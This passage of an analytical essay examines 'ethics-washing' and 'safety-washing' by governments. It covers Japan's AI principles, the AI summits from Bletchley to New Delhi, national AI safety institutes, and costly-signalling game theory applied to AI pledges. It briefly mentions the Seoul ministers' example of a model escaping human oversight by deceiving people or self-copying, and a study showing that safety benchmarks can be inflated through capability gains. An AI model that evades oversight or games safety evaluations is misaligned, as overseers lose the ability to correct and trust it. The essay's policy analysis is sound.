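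Wright found that ethics served several purposes in this process, including helping research proceed and reassuring the public. Japanese policy follows the ELSI ("ethical, legal and social implications") model, which grew out of the Human Genome Project. As Japan practises it, ethicists deal with the consequences of a technology after engineers have set its direction. To reassure the public, officials presented the risks of AI as belonging to a science-fiction future, which left researchers free to carry on.

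Publishing AI ethics guidelines also brought Japan prestige. Its delegates presented the guidelines at the OECD, the G7 and the G20, and all three interviewees believed that this had influenced the OECD's principles. Wright suspects that the government mainly wanted voters at home to see it leading. One interviewee said that the phrase "AI network society" came out of a struggle between three ministries over which of them would be in charge of AI. The communications ministry added "network" because it was responsible for networks.

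Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and the council discussed a matching principle that would have prohibited the military development or use of AI. An interviewee recalled that other members hesitated because it was "really scary to write that kind of thing in an official Japanese document". The council dropped the idea so that its principles could win international agreement, including from the United States and China. This account comes from one person, but it matches what happened in Europe, where autonomous weapons were the only red line that never became law in any form.

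Wright calls the result "ethics-washing on a national scale" because the principles lack detail, definitions and enforcement, and do nothing about the inequalities they promise to overcome. For example, the Social Principles describe a society in which gender is no longer a barrier, but women made up 13.8 per cent of the group that wrote them. All nine programme managers of Moonshot, a government research programme worth ¥100 billion, were Japanese men.

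These figures show a gap between what the government claimed and what it did, and the government is responsible for that gap because it chooses its own committees. But the figures cover who wrote the principles and who ran the research, not how Japanese ministries, hospitals or police forces use AI. Three interviews with committee members could not have shown that either.

The complaint about enforcement is weaker as a charge of washing, because guidelines that state in capitals that they are not a step towards regulation do not mislead anybody about their force. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, describes the 2017 guidelines as "state-induced self-regulation", which is more or less how the government presented them. According to CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, the Social Principles aim to realise values through AI, not to restrict AI in order to protect them.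 Critics may think this a bad policy, but the government did not disguise it. Japanese policy also goes beyond soft law. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* reports that the government amends sector-specific laws when it sees a need for binding rules.

### What a state could be escaping

Wagner's mechanism needs an authority above the speaker, because a company can use voluntary ethics to put off a law that someone else could impose. The Japanese cabinet and the member states of UNESCO have no such authority above them. This is the first point where the comparison between governments and companies fails, though only in part, since a state can still have something to avoid.

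When a government is accused of ethics-washing, the closest match to the regulator is the state's own legislature. A police ministry that wants to keep using face recognition can publish an ethics code and tell parliament that a statute would be premature, as a company might tell a regulator. This comparison works only where parliament might act against the ministry. A cabinet with a firm majority can decline to introduce the bill, so it has less need to use ethics as an excuse.

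Courts are harder to put off with an ethics code, because judges apply existing law. A code would help a government in court only if it changed the law or how judges read it. Some UNESCO delegates feared something like this when they objected that readers might conclude that human rights were no longer fit for purpose and should be replaced by ethics. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the other delegates kept it.

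The European Commission was itself the regulator, so when it published guidelines first, the companies were the ones who stood to gain from any delay in regulation. The Australian government did something similar when it certified gas companies as carbon neutral. A government that washes on behalf of an industry deserves a different accusation from one that washes to protect its own police, and critics of the EU guidelines did not always say which they meant.

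A treaty threatens a state less than a statute threatens a company, because a state can refuse to join. But refusing is awkward when allies are signing, and a non-binding text lets a state take part without giving up much. In the AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, Japan's delegates argued for a non-binding approach, with rules for particular sectors where necessary. They may sincerely have believed that this was better for innovation. If they hoped to prevent a treaty, they failed, because the Council of Europe produced a binding one in 2024. By CAIDP's count, 45 countries, including Japan, had signed or ratified it by 2026.

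UNESCO could in principle have prepared a convention, which member states would have had to write into national law, but the General Conference asked for a recommendation from the start, in November 2019. If governments avoided obligations at UNESCO, they did so then, before anyone had drafted text about trade-offs. The bargaining that Vică and colleagues watched in April 2021 could change the text's wording but not whether it was binding.

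**Public distrust** is the closest thing a government has to a company's fear of losing customers, and Wright's account of ethics as reassurance fits it well. But since citizens can't switch to a competitor, distrust threatens a government only when it leads to lost votes, lawsuits or a refusal to cooperate, such as patients withholding their health records. Ethics can therefore protect a government by reassuring the public, as it does a company, if the public has some such way to act on its distrust.

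The mechanism is weakest against a rival state's countermeasures, because the rival has good reason to discount an ethics code that its adversary could quickly drop.

Anyone who applies the company version of the charge to a government should therefore be able to name the body that would otherwise have acted. Wright does not identify a bill that the Social Principles stopped. That leaves the broader charge that Japan's conduct did not match its words, which does not depend on a regulator, unlike a charge under Metzinger's narrower definition of ethics-washing as delaying or replacing regulation.

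### Bietti's warning about ethics bashing

*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) argues against treating ethics itself as the problem, a conclusion critics may draw after seeing governments bargain over it. Bietti accepts that technology companies use ethics as a front, but objects that some of their critics now see moral philosophy as nothing else. In Bietti's view, these critics mistakenly treat ethics as a communications strategy, see it as a rival to political representation and organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. For Bietti, ethics is a mode of inquiry that can be used to evaluate competing policies, and it does not favour self-regulation or any other scheme.

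The attitude is still common. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post, describes AI ethicists as recruits to a "propaganda mill" for billionaires. It may be right about what many companies want from the ethicists they hire, but the motives of a company or a government don't determine whether an ethicist's argument is sound.

The first of Bietti's three mistakes matters particularly with governments. If Wright is correct, Japanese officials treated ethics largely as a way to reassure people, and a critic who concludes that ethics is only public relations has accepted the officials' view of it. Green (2021) argues that the real dispute is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, which describes the UNESCO session rather well. Few delegates opposed ethics, but they disagreed about whether it included duties beyond the law and about which governments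 would decide.

Critics of governments also need ethics more than critics of companies do. Someone who thinks a company's principles are a sham can demand a law in their place. A government writes the law, so its surveillance may be legal, and a critic must then appeal to something else. Human rights law can partly fill that role, but only where the state has accepted the relevant treaty, and existing treaties may not cover a new use of AI. The UNESCO delegates who wanted to rely only on human rights law were guarding against a real danger, but their approach would have left critics with little to appeal to in those cases.

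Bietti's view has a weakness that governments can exploit. Inquiry can go on indefinitely and, as in the EU's expert group, delay work on law. When a government announces that it is studying the ethics of a system it already uses, critics can take the study seriously and still ask when it will end, which office must act on the findings, and whether the system will stay in use in the meantime.

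## Safety-washing, the AI summits and government safety institutes, 2022 to 2026

Critics already had the word "safetywashing" when governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023. Adam Scholl had proposed it in July 2022, in a post for people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It may be older, since one reader who had worked in AI ethics remembered hearing it often in 2018. Scholl pointed out that the field was attracting money and attention, which gave more people a reason to present their projects as better for safety than they were. For instance, one new company was training AI to operate all kinds of software and promoted this as the safest route to general intelligence.

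Lizka Vaintrob drafted a similar piece, *Beware safety-washing* (2023), without having seen Scholl's. It describes how a company can overstate its concern for safety. The company can pick whichever theory of safety suits it, or start a safety team that appears in the press but has little power inside the firm. It can also use the word "safety" for something the public finds easier to like, such as a chatbot that is less biased or hateful.

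Two of the harms Vaintrob lists also apply to governments. People who feel secure stop preparing for the danger, and an organisation that already gets credit for safety has less reason to pay for it. Scholl and Vaintrob were writing about companies, but a government can create false security on a larger scale, because many people assume that checking dangerous products is its job.

The meaning of "safety-washing" has since loosened. *Safety Washing* (2026), a conference paper that presents the term as new, applies it to current tests that systematically overestimate how safe language models are. Overestimation is a serious problem, but it can happen without anybody making a false claim or gaining from it, so an accusation against a government needs the older sense.

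### Why safety is harder to audit than emissions

Scholl and Vaintrob relied on examples, but in *Safetywashing* Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score models, allow the practice. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability into one capability score per model, which captured 70.8 per cent of the variation, and compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. Around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The correlation was 82.2 per cent for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. A developer could therefore raise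 such a safety score by training a bigger model and report the gain as progress on safety. Three common tests of bias had low correlations with capability, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they prefer (−66.8 per cent), and on withholding knowledge useful for biological weapons (−87.5 per cent). Truthfulness matters even if it improves with scale alone, but a better score on a test that tracks capability is poor evidence of any extra work on safety.

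AI safety has no unit like the tonnes of carbon dioxide that critics of Australia's climate pledges could count. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also be more useful to someone planning an attack, so whether it is "safer" depends on which risk the auditor is assessing. The catastrophes that worry people most have not happened, so nobody can count them. Results can depend on the choice of measure even for a narrow property such as calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration mostly tracks accuracy, while another hardly does.

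Experts also disagree about which work reduces the risk. Many alignment researchers think it is essential to learn how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues reply that the tests used in this work actually measure capability, and that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Some safety engineers think that neither side is doing safety engineering. Calling a government's safety programme a sham therefore means taking a side in a scientific dispute, and two people can make the same accusation for opposite reasons.

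### Two opposite charges about Bletchley

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous capabilities. The countries and the EU set no deadlines for this work, but agreed to meet again in 2024.

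Three weeks later Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the charge of safety-washing in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Dobbe argued that talk of superintelligence had no support outside science fiction and drew attention away from harms and human rights violations that researchers had already documented. Dobbe also denied that AI companies were doing safety work in the engineer's sense. The companies train models to give more acceptable and reliable answers, but more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm comes from how software interacts with people and other systems. On this view the largest models are dangerous because nobody understands them well enough to approve them as safe, a familiar problem in engineering.

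Dobbe therefore distrusted testing and licensing, the remedies that many people worried about catastrophe prefer. Dobbe compared AI companies to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive, despite a certification system, had staff retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a result came back negative. Nine people died in the outbreak. Dobbe expected AI companies to treat tests of their models the same way.

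Dobbe might change position if, for example, governments applied system safety, the discipline used in aviation and nuclear power, to whole processes that use AI, whether the model is large or small. Dobbe also wanted firm legal limits and a say for people already harmed by AI systems in which risks are acceptable. The next summit, in Korea, could have started on this.

The charge is partly right. The Bletchley signatories did mention bias, privacy and fairness, and they noted that AI already affected housing, employment and justice. But their agenda for future work covered only frontier risk, meaning risk from the most capable models. It is less clear that this focus displaced other regulation. The EU adopted the AI Act, with its ban on social scoring, in June 2024, and Dobbe did not name a rule that any government had dropped because of the summit. The remark about science fiction also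 looks weaker now. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observed in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that by early 2025 even experts who used to dismiss the companies' forecasts were becoming less sceptical as models passed a series of hard tests.

The opposite charge is that governments spoke seriously about catastrophic risk but agreed to nothing that would reduce it. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called the result "summit pageantry" and criticised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for not producing a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. Advocates of AI safety were at first kinder to Bletchley. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, credits Bletchley with a serious focus on catastrophic risk and applies the phrase "pantomime of progress" only to what came later. As proof that governments are serious, these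 critics would want an international agreement that stops or slows a company when its models become too dangerous.

No single act could clear a government of both charges. Many safety advocates would have counted a British licence requirement for the largest models as the first real constraint, but Dobbe had already called licensing a dangerous route that would help companies hide their products from scrutiny. Restricting automated decisions about welfare benefits might have satisfied Dobbe, but the advocates would have seen no change in the risk they cared about. Vaintrob had listed talking about bias under the name of "safety" as a safety-washing trick. The two camps agree that voluntary promises by companies are not enough, and both would accuse a government that imposed no requirements.

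### From Seoul to New Delhi

The series continued for three more summits. Over that time the number of endorsements rose and the promises became vaguer.

| Summit | Endorsed the main text | Notable refusals | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Joint research on frontier risk and a meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
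| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | Priorities such as open AI models and narrower digital divides |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | No major AI power | Notice of several voluntary frameworks |

Ministers made the most concrete promise in Seoul. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Examples included a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen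 work on severe AI risks* presented this to the press more firmly, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the commitment, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Sixteen AI companies also signed voluntary commitments in Seoul to publish their safety protocols. Outsiders could check whether a company had done so, but the governments made no comparable commitments themselves.

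The proposals on thresholds did not appear in the Paris statement. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, reported that participants moved presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks to hotels around the city. The organisers gave a back room to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments at Bletchley. Transformer wrote that Paris had ignored the Seoul promises entirely. RUSI was slightly milder, writing that the draft statement alluded to the aims of Bletchley in the most cursory way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Transformer that the failure to address catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

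Business Standard (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement at the Paris summit. The United States refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Times of London had reported that American officials did not want the statement to mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The British government also refused, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions of national security.

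The British reason looks weaker because a year later, in February 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which is vaguer than the Paris text that the first two had rejected. In the full text, reprinted in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), the word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and "safety" and "risk" do not occur. The endorsers mostly "take note of" frameworks, platforms and playbooks that nobody has to use. On security, they recognise the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as producing large investments but few binding commitments. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).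 It seems that the large powers could accept vague wording, and that their objections in Paris were to other things in the statement or to the politics around it.

Except on the scientific work, none of the later texts reports whether governments had done what they promised at the previous summit. The Bletchley governments wanted a report on the state of the evidence and got one, and the ministers in Seoul took note of its interim version. The work on thresholds had a deadline, but governments did not announce at either of the next two summits that they had met it, or explain why they had not.

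The charge of safety-washing fits the New Delhi declaration worst, even though it is the emptiest text, because governments there advertised access, skills and growth. Safety advocates call that a dereliction, but the declaration does not claim to protect anyone from dangerous models. The charge fits Seoul much better, because ministers there described severe risks in detail, took credit for acting on them, and dropped the matter within nine months. Bletchley is in between, because its signatories promised mainly research and meetings and delivered both.

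The summits also left out governments' own use of AI in war. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that it covers only civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and governments discussed military AI at a separate series of meetings. Unlike most of the critics, Csernatoni complained that the lack of rules left governments, as well as companies, free to push ahead with military applications and mass surveillance.

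### Crying wolf

Luciano Floridi, who had sat on both the EU's expert group and Google's council, argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that repeated warnings about AI lose their effect when nothing follows from them. He thinks the warnings are true, unlike the boy's in Aesop's fable, but people learn that nobody will act on the next one either. Each new declaration then counts for less, much as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints too many.

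Floridi is not against soft law as such. Decades of non-binding data protection principles shaped the GDPR, and Floridi calls soft law of this kind "iterative", because it moves towards binding rules. Soft law is "substitutive" when it takes their place. A drafter can look for four signs of the iterative kind:

- a sunset clause or a review
- a stated role as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable
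- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though even one with all of them can fail if governments lose interest. Floridi finds none in the UNESCO Recommendation or the New Delhi Declaration, and also classes the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts as substitutive. Only the OECD's principles arguably pass, since OECD members already review one another's policies. These judgments are a little harsh, because UNESCO's readiness reviews are a weak form of monitoring and the Seoul ministers did set a date, though not for anything binding. Still, a missed date that nobody mentions afterwards is good evidence for Floridi's larger point.

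The theory explains why governments sign. Taking part demands nothing of them and refusing looks bad, so they join and change little. Members of the public see the activity and reasonably infer that someone is in charge. Campaigners know better, but they spend scarce time on advisory panels, and officials can answer demands for legislation by pointing to the existing process. An accusation of washing requires that the government benefit in this way, which can happen without a plan. Floridi admits that an honest failure to agree and a deliberate effort to keep rules weak produce the same kind of document.

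It is harder to show that declarations make binding rules less likely. Floridi says the argument would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had raised the chance of a binding agreement. The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024, midway through the series of summits, but negotiations had begun before Bletchley, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Some of Floridi's evidence is weak. Floridi points to Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that raised automated debts against welfare recipients, and to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020, as harms in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles. But both governments set up these systems before endorsing the OECD's principles in 2019, so reassurance from the principles cannot explain why people accepted the systems. Floridi also cites a contested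 finding by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway that states which ratify human rights treaties sometimes have worse records. Those treaties are binding, so if the finding is right, the problem is a lack of enforcement, and turning the Seoul statement into a treaty would not have been enough.

Floridi compares the summits with fifteen years of self-regulation by technology companies, which ended when the EU passed laws. He partly concedes that the comparison fails on this last point, since governments have no legislator above them.

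### Safety institutes and the test of a symbolic office

The summits' most substantial product was a new kind of public office. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the British government launched what a minister told Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute, to test models and research their risks. The United States also announced one. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on the subject. The European Commission set up an AI Office, which studies models and enforces part of the AI Act. China formed an association of existing testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

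A safety institute has employees and equipment, so it is more than a declaration. Google's nine-day council had eminent members, though, and it still arguably failed the test from organisation theory, which is in effect whether others could easily do without an office. That council belonged to the company whose conduct it was meant to improve, whereas a safety institute belongs to a government and examines private companies' products. The test for an institute is therefore whether those companies would have to do anything differently if it closed.

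Access to models comes first, because an institute can't test a model without it. The British and American institutes at first had only the access that companies chose to give them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that covered major new models before and after release. Such agreements are useful, but a company can withdraw access or grant it only a few days before a launch. The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent.

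Most of the institutes lack the power to delay a release. Neither the British nor the American government gave its institute a legal power to stop a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one, under powers that the AI Act scheduled to begin in August 2026, but a company does not need its approval before a launch. In China, the internet regulator can hold a product back. It has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, and political content is one of its main concerns. The Chinese experts who came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risk belong to a separate organisation, the testing association.

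**A duty to publish** would let outsiders judge whether testing changes anything. Ministers in Seoul planned for their institutes to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with the institutes. The British and American institutes have published results, including joint reports in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they did so voluntarily and with the companies' cooperation, and no law requires them to continue.

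**Security from being renamed or redirected** is the easiest to check, because two governments have already renamed their institutes. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as freeing innovators from limits. Neither government needed to pass a law. The EU's AI Office is better protected because its tasks are set out in a regulation, which only the EU's legislators can change. They can change legislation quite quickly, as they did in 2026 when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

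The two camps that disagreed about Bletchley can read the British change in opposite ways. For someone who shares Dobbe's view, the government had now said openly that the institute would not deal with present harms such as bias. For someone worried about catastrophe, an institute that concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks was closer to what Bletchley had been about, whatever its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after Paris for this narrow focus on security, partly because the American government was more likely to cooperate on it than on broad regulation. Ren and colleagues' results also give the narrower remit some support. Bigger models do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge, so developers cannot improve their scores just by building a bigger model.

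A change of name is therefore weak evidence that the institute's work has changed, but strong evidence that its remit is insecure, since a minister who can remove one subject by announcement can presumably remove another.

### Testing without legal powers

There is a reasonable case for starting institutes without legal powers. In 2023 no government knew how to measure the risks a law would have had to cover, and a badly chosen threshold would have been hard to remove. Engineers may also show more to a tester who cannot fine them. An institute can meet two of the three conditions for power without a statute. It helps companies cope with uncertainty about how their models might be misused, and it can be hard to replace because a state's experts on biological or nuclear weapons know things that no private company may lawfully know.

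There is some evidence that such testing changes products. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the British and American institutes with finding security flaws in one of its AI agents, which it then fixed. By then both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names. No law required the fix, but it cost little and any sensible company would have wanted it.

A finding that would delay a company by months is a harder case. An institute that depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften or withhold such a finding so that it will see the next model. This is Dobbe's peanut problem with a public official as the tester. It can happen without bad faith if the director believes, perhaps correctly, that some access is better than none. The institute fails the remaining condition for power here because the company's work would go on without it.

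A single documented case of a company holding back a valuable model because a government tester objected would considerably weaken the charge that government testing is symbolic, while a record of companies overruling testers would strengthen it just as much. But a voluntary arrangement gives neither side much reason to publish a disagreement, so the public is more likely to hear about flaws that a company agreed to fix.

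## Costly signals as a test of state commitments, from 2023

When a government promises restraint in AI, a rival government has less evidence to judge that promise than a safety institute has to judge a company's model, because the institute can test the model. The rival has only the promise, some intelligence and a guess about what the other side wants, and it must decide whether to slow its own programme. Game theorists have studied this problem for decades, usually in the context of tariffs, alliances or missiles. They advise looking at what the government making the promise would lose if the promise were false.

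### When cheap talk works

A statement that costs the speaker nothing to make or to break is cheap talk, and most summit declarations come close to it. Cheap talk can still carry information, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. In their model a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Lying costs nothing. They showed that when the two want different things, the sender can at best credibly report a range in which the truth lies, and never the exact truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired them, but the theorem was correct.)

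Suppose a government knows how dangerous its secret AI programme is to a rival, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rival thinks every value equally likely. The rival wants countermeasures that match the danger, and the government wants them 0.1 lower. The rival can't trust a precise report, because it knows that if it believed whatever it heard, the government would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.4.

A vague report can still inform the rival. If the government announces only whether the danger is below or above 0.7, the rival responds with countermeasures at the middle of the announced range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A government whose programme has a danger of 0.5 would like countermeasures of 0.4, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "below". At a danger of 0.8 it would like 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully reports "above". But if the gap between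 what the two sides want grows to 0.25, no dividing line works and the rival learns nothing.

According to Crawford and Sobel, costless messages are generally more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example in which such messages work very well. A group votes on whether to go hunting, the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins in, and each member privately knows what taking part would cost them. No one gains by lying about whether they are willing to hunt, so everyone votes honestly.

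Some AI diplomacy resembles the stag hunt. Governments that all want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have little reason to mislead each other about how to measure it, which may be why the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley went much better than the later promises. An arms race is different because each side wants the other to slow down, regardless of its own plans. A government therefore has the same reason to promise restraint whether it intends to hold back or to race, and a rival can't tell from the promise which it will do.

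### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal can reveal intentions because the sender loses something by making it or by going back on it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces one version to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments credible by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise and would suffer at home for backing down. They sink costs by taking a loss at once, for instance by mobilising troops.

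Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. This may not hold for AI declarations, because Fearon's leaders choose how large a cost to create, while a state that signs a declaration usually accepts whatever cost the text and its audience impose for breaking it.

Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two signals differ in two ways. The sender bears the cost either now or later, and either in every case or only after breaking its word. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples below are theirs.

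| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can the sender avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
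| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss if it backs down. Strictly, this definition fits only two kinds of signal, tying hands and reducible costs, because a state bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word.

The examples also vary in strength. A public commitment constrains a government only if some audience will punish it for breaking the commitment. The ministers in Seoul missed their deadline on risk thresholds and faced no visible penalty. Testing facilities are expensive, but a government that intends to race would want them too, at least to find out whether its models work.

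Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year. Some installment costs are easy to stop paying, and Quek notes that a promise to keep paying them may need tied hands to be believable. A government's promise to fund a safety institute for ten years has this problem, since a later budget can cut the funding.

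Quek also ran controlled experiments on how people judge credibility. For three of the mechanisms, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, and only high-cost signals gained credibility. With reducible costs, credibility rose with each increase in cost. If foreign ministries judge signals as the participants did, a modest testing budget may earn a government no more trust than a press release.

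The CSET case study of military AI looks at how the major powers signal their intentions on autonomous weapons. A state that opens a weapons programme to show its limits also tends to show rivals how the weapon works, and officials without enough technical context may misread what the state reveals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* therefore advises governments to consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

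The second case study covers "democratic AI", the American government's effort to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into AI. CSET found that this sent a powerful message about American values but risked a break with partners who did not share them and exposed the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

An accusation of ethics-washing is a charge of hypocrisy, so it acts as a breach cost, a penalty for breaking a promise. Critics who make the accusation accurately help turn cheap talk into a costly signal. Critics who make it against every government have the opposite effect, because a government that expects the accusation anyway loses nothing more by earning it. The penalty also falls only on governments that made the promise, so a state that never promised democratic AI can run a surveillance system without being hypocritical.

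### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how large a breach cost has to be. Two states can each sign a pledge not to race in AI. A signature that the rival believes is worth *b* = 6 to either of them, because the rival slows down. Racing is worth *g* = 2 to a restrained state and *g* = 10 to a racing state. A state that signs and then races pays a breach cost *k*. Each state has three options worth considering:

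- sign and comply, for a payoff of *b*
- sign and race, for *b* + *g* − *k*
- race without signing, for *g*.

| Breach cost | State | Sign and comply | Sign and race | Race unsigned | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | Restrained | 6 | 7 | 2 | Sign and race |
| *k* = 1 | Racing | 6 | 15 | 10 | Sign and race |
| *k* = 5 | Restrained | 6 | 3 | 2 | Sign and comply |
| *k* = 5 | Racing | 6 | 11 | 10 | Sign and race |
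| *k* = 8 | Restrained | 6 | 0 | 2 | Sign and comply |
| *k* = 8 | Racing | 6 | 8 | 10 | Race unsigned |

With a breach cost of 1, both states sign and cheat, so the list of signatories is uninformative. With a breach cost of 5, the restrained state keeps its word, but the racing state still signs and cheats. The signatures distinguish the two states only at a breach cost of 8.

Two thresholds explain the pattern. A state that plans to race anyway compares *b* + *g* − *k* with *g*, so a false signature pays only if *k* is below *b*. **A breach cost above *b* screens out false signers**, however much they want to race. A state that has already signed compares *b* with *b* + *g* − *k*, so it complies only if *k* is above *g*. **A breach cost above *g* binds whoever has signed.**

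The thresholds can differ. At *k* = 8 the racing state does not sign, but if it had already signed, as can happen when a new government inherits an old signature, it would race, because 10 is more than 8. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. Here a single breach cost serves as both a signal and a commitment, but at different levels.

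Punishment alone can't make the racing state restrain itself. With *b* at 6, a higher *k* only deters it from signing, and it races outside the agreement. For it to sign and comply, signing must also be worth more than racing. If *b* and *k* were both 11, the racing state would get 11 by complying and 10 by doing anything else.

The value of *b* depends on the rival's trust, so a sceptical rival lowers it. Some scepticism helps the test work. If the rival only half believes signatures and *b* falls to 3, a breach cost of 5 is enough to keep the racing state from signing, since cheating would give it 8 and racing openly gives it 10. The restrained state still signs, because 3 is more than 2. But if the rival believes almost nothing and *b* falls to 1, the restrained state also does better by racing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, fears an outcome like this. In *Finding Ways to Credibly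 Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he expects those afraid of being outcompeted to cut more corners on safety if developers and states have no credible ways to show that their AI work is not threatening.

A sunk entry fee that every signatory pays does not separate the states by itself. Without a breach cost, a false signature is worth 6 to each state, so a fee deters both or neither. A fee can help when combined with a breach cost. With *k* at 5 and a fee of 2, the restrained state gets 4 by signing and complying, while the racing state gets 9 by signing and cheating, less than the 10 it gets by staying out.

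A deposit works better than a fee. If each state hands over 8 on signing and gets it back for complying, the payoffs are the same as with a breach cost of 8, but no one has to be willing to punish a powerful state afterwards. Someone must still hold the deposit and judge who has complied.

The example assumes that the rival always finds out about a breach. If the chance of that is only one in four, the penalty must be 32 for the expected penalty to be 8. The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker that knows its own payoffs, and no government is like that. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but an outsider needs to make the same comparisons among *b*, *g* and *k*.

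### Legal form and depth

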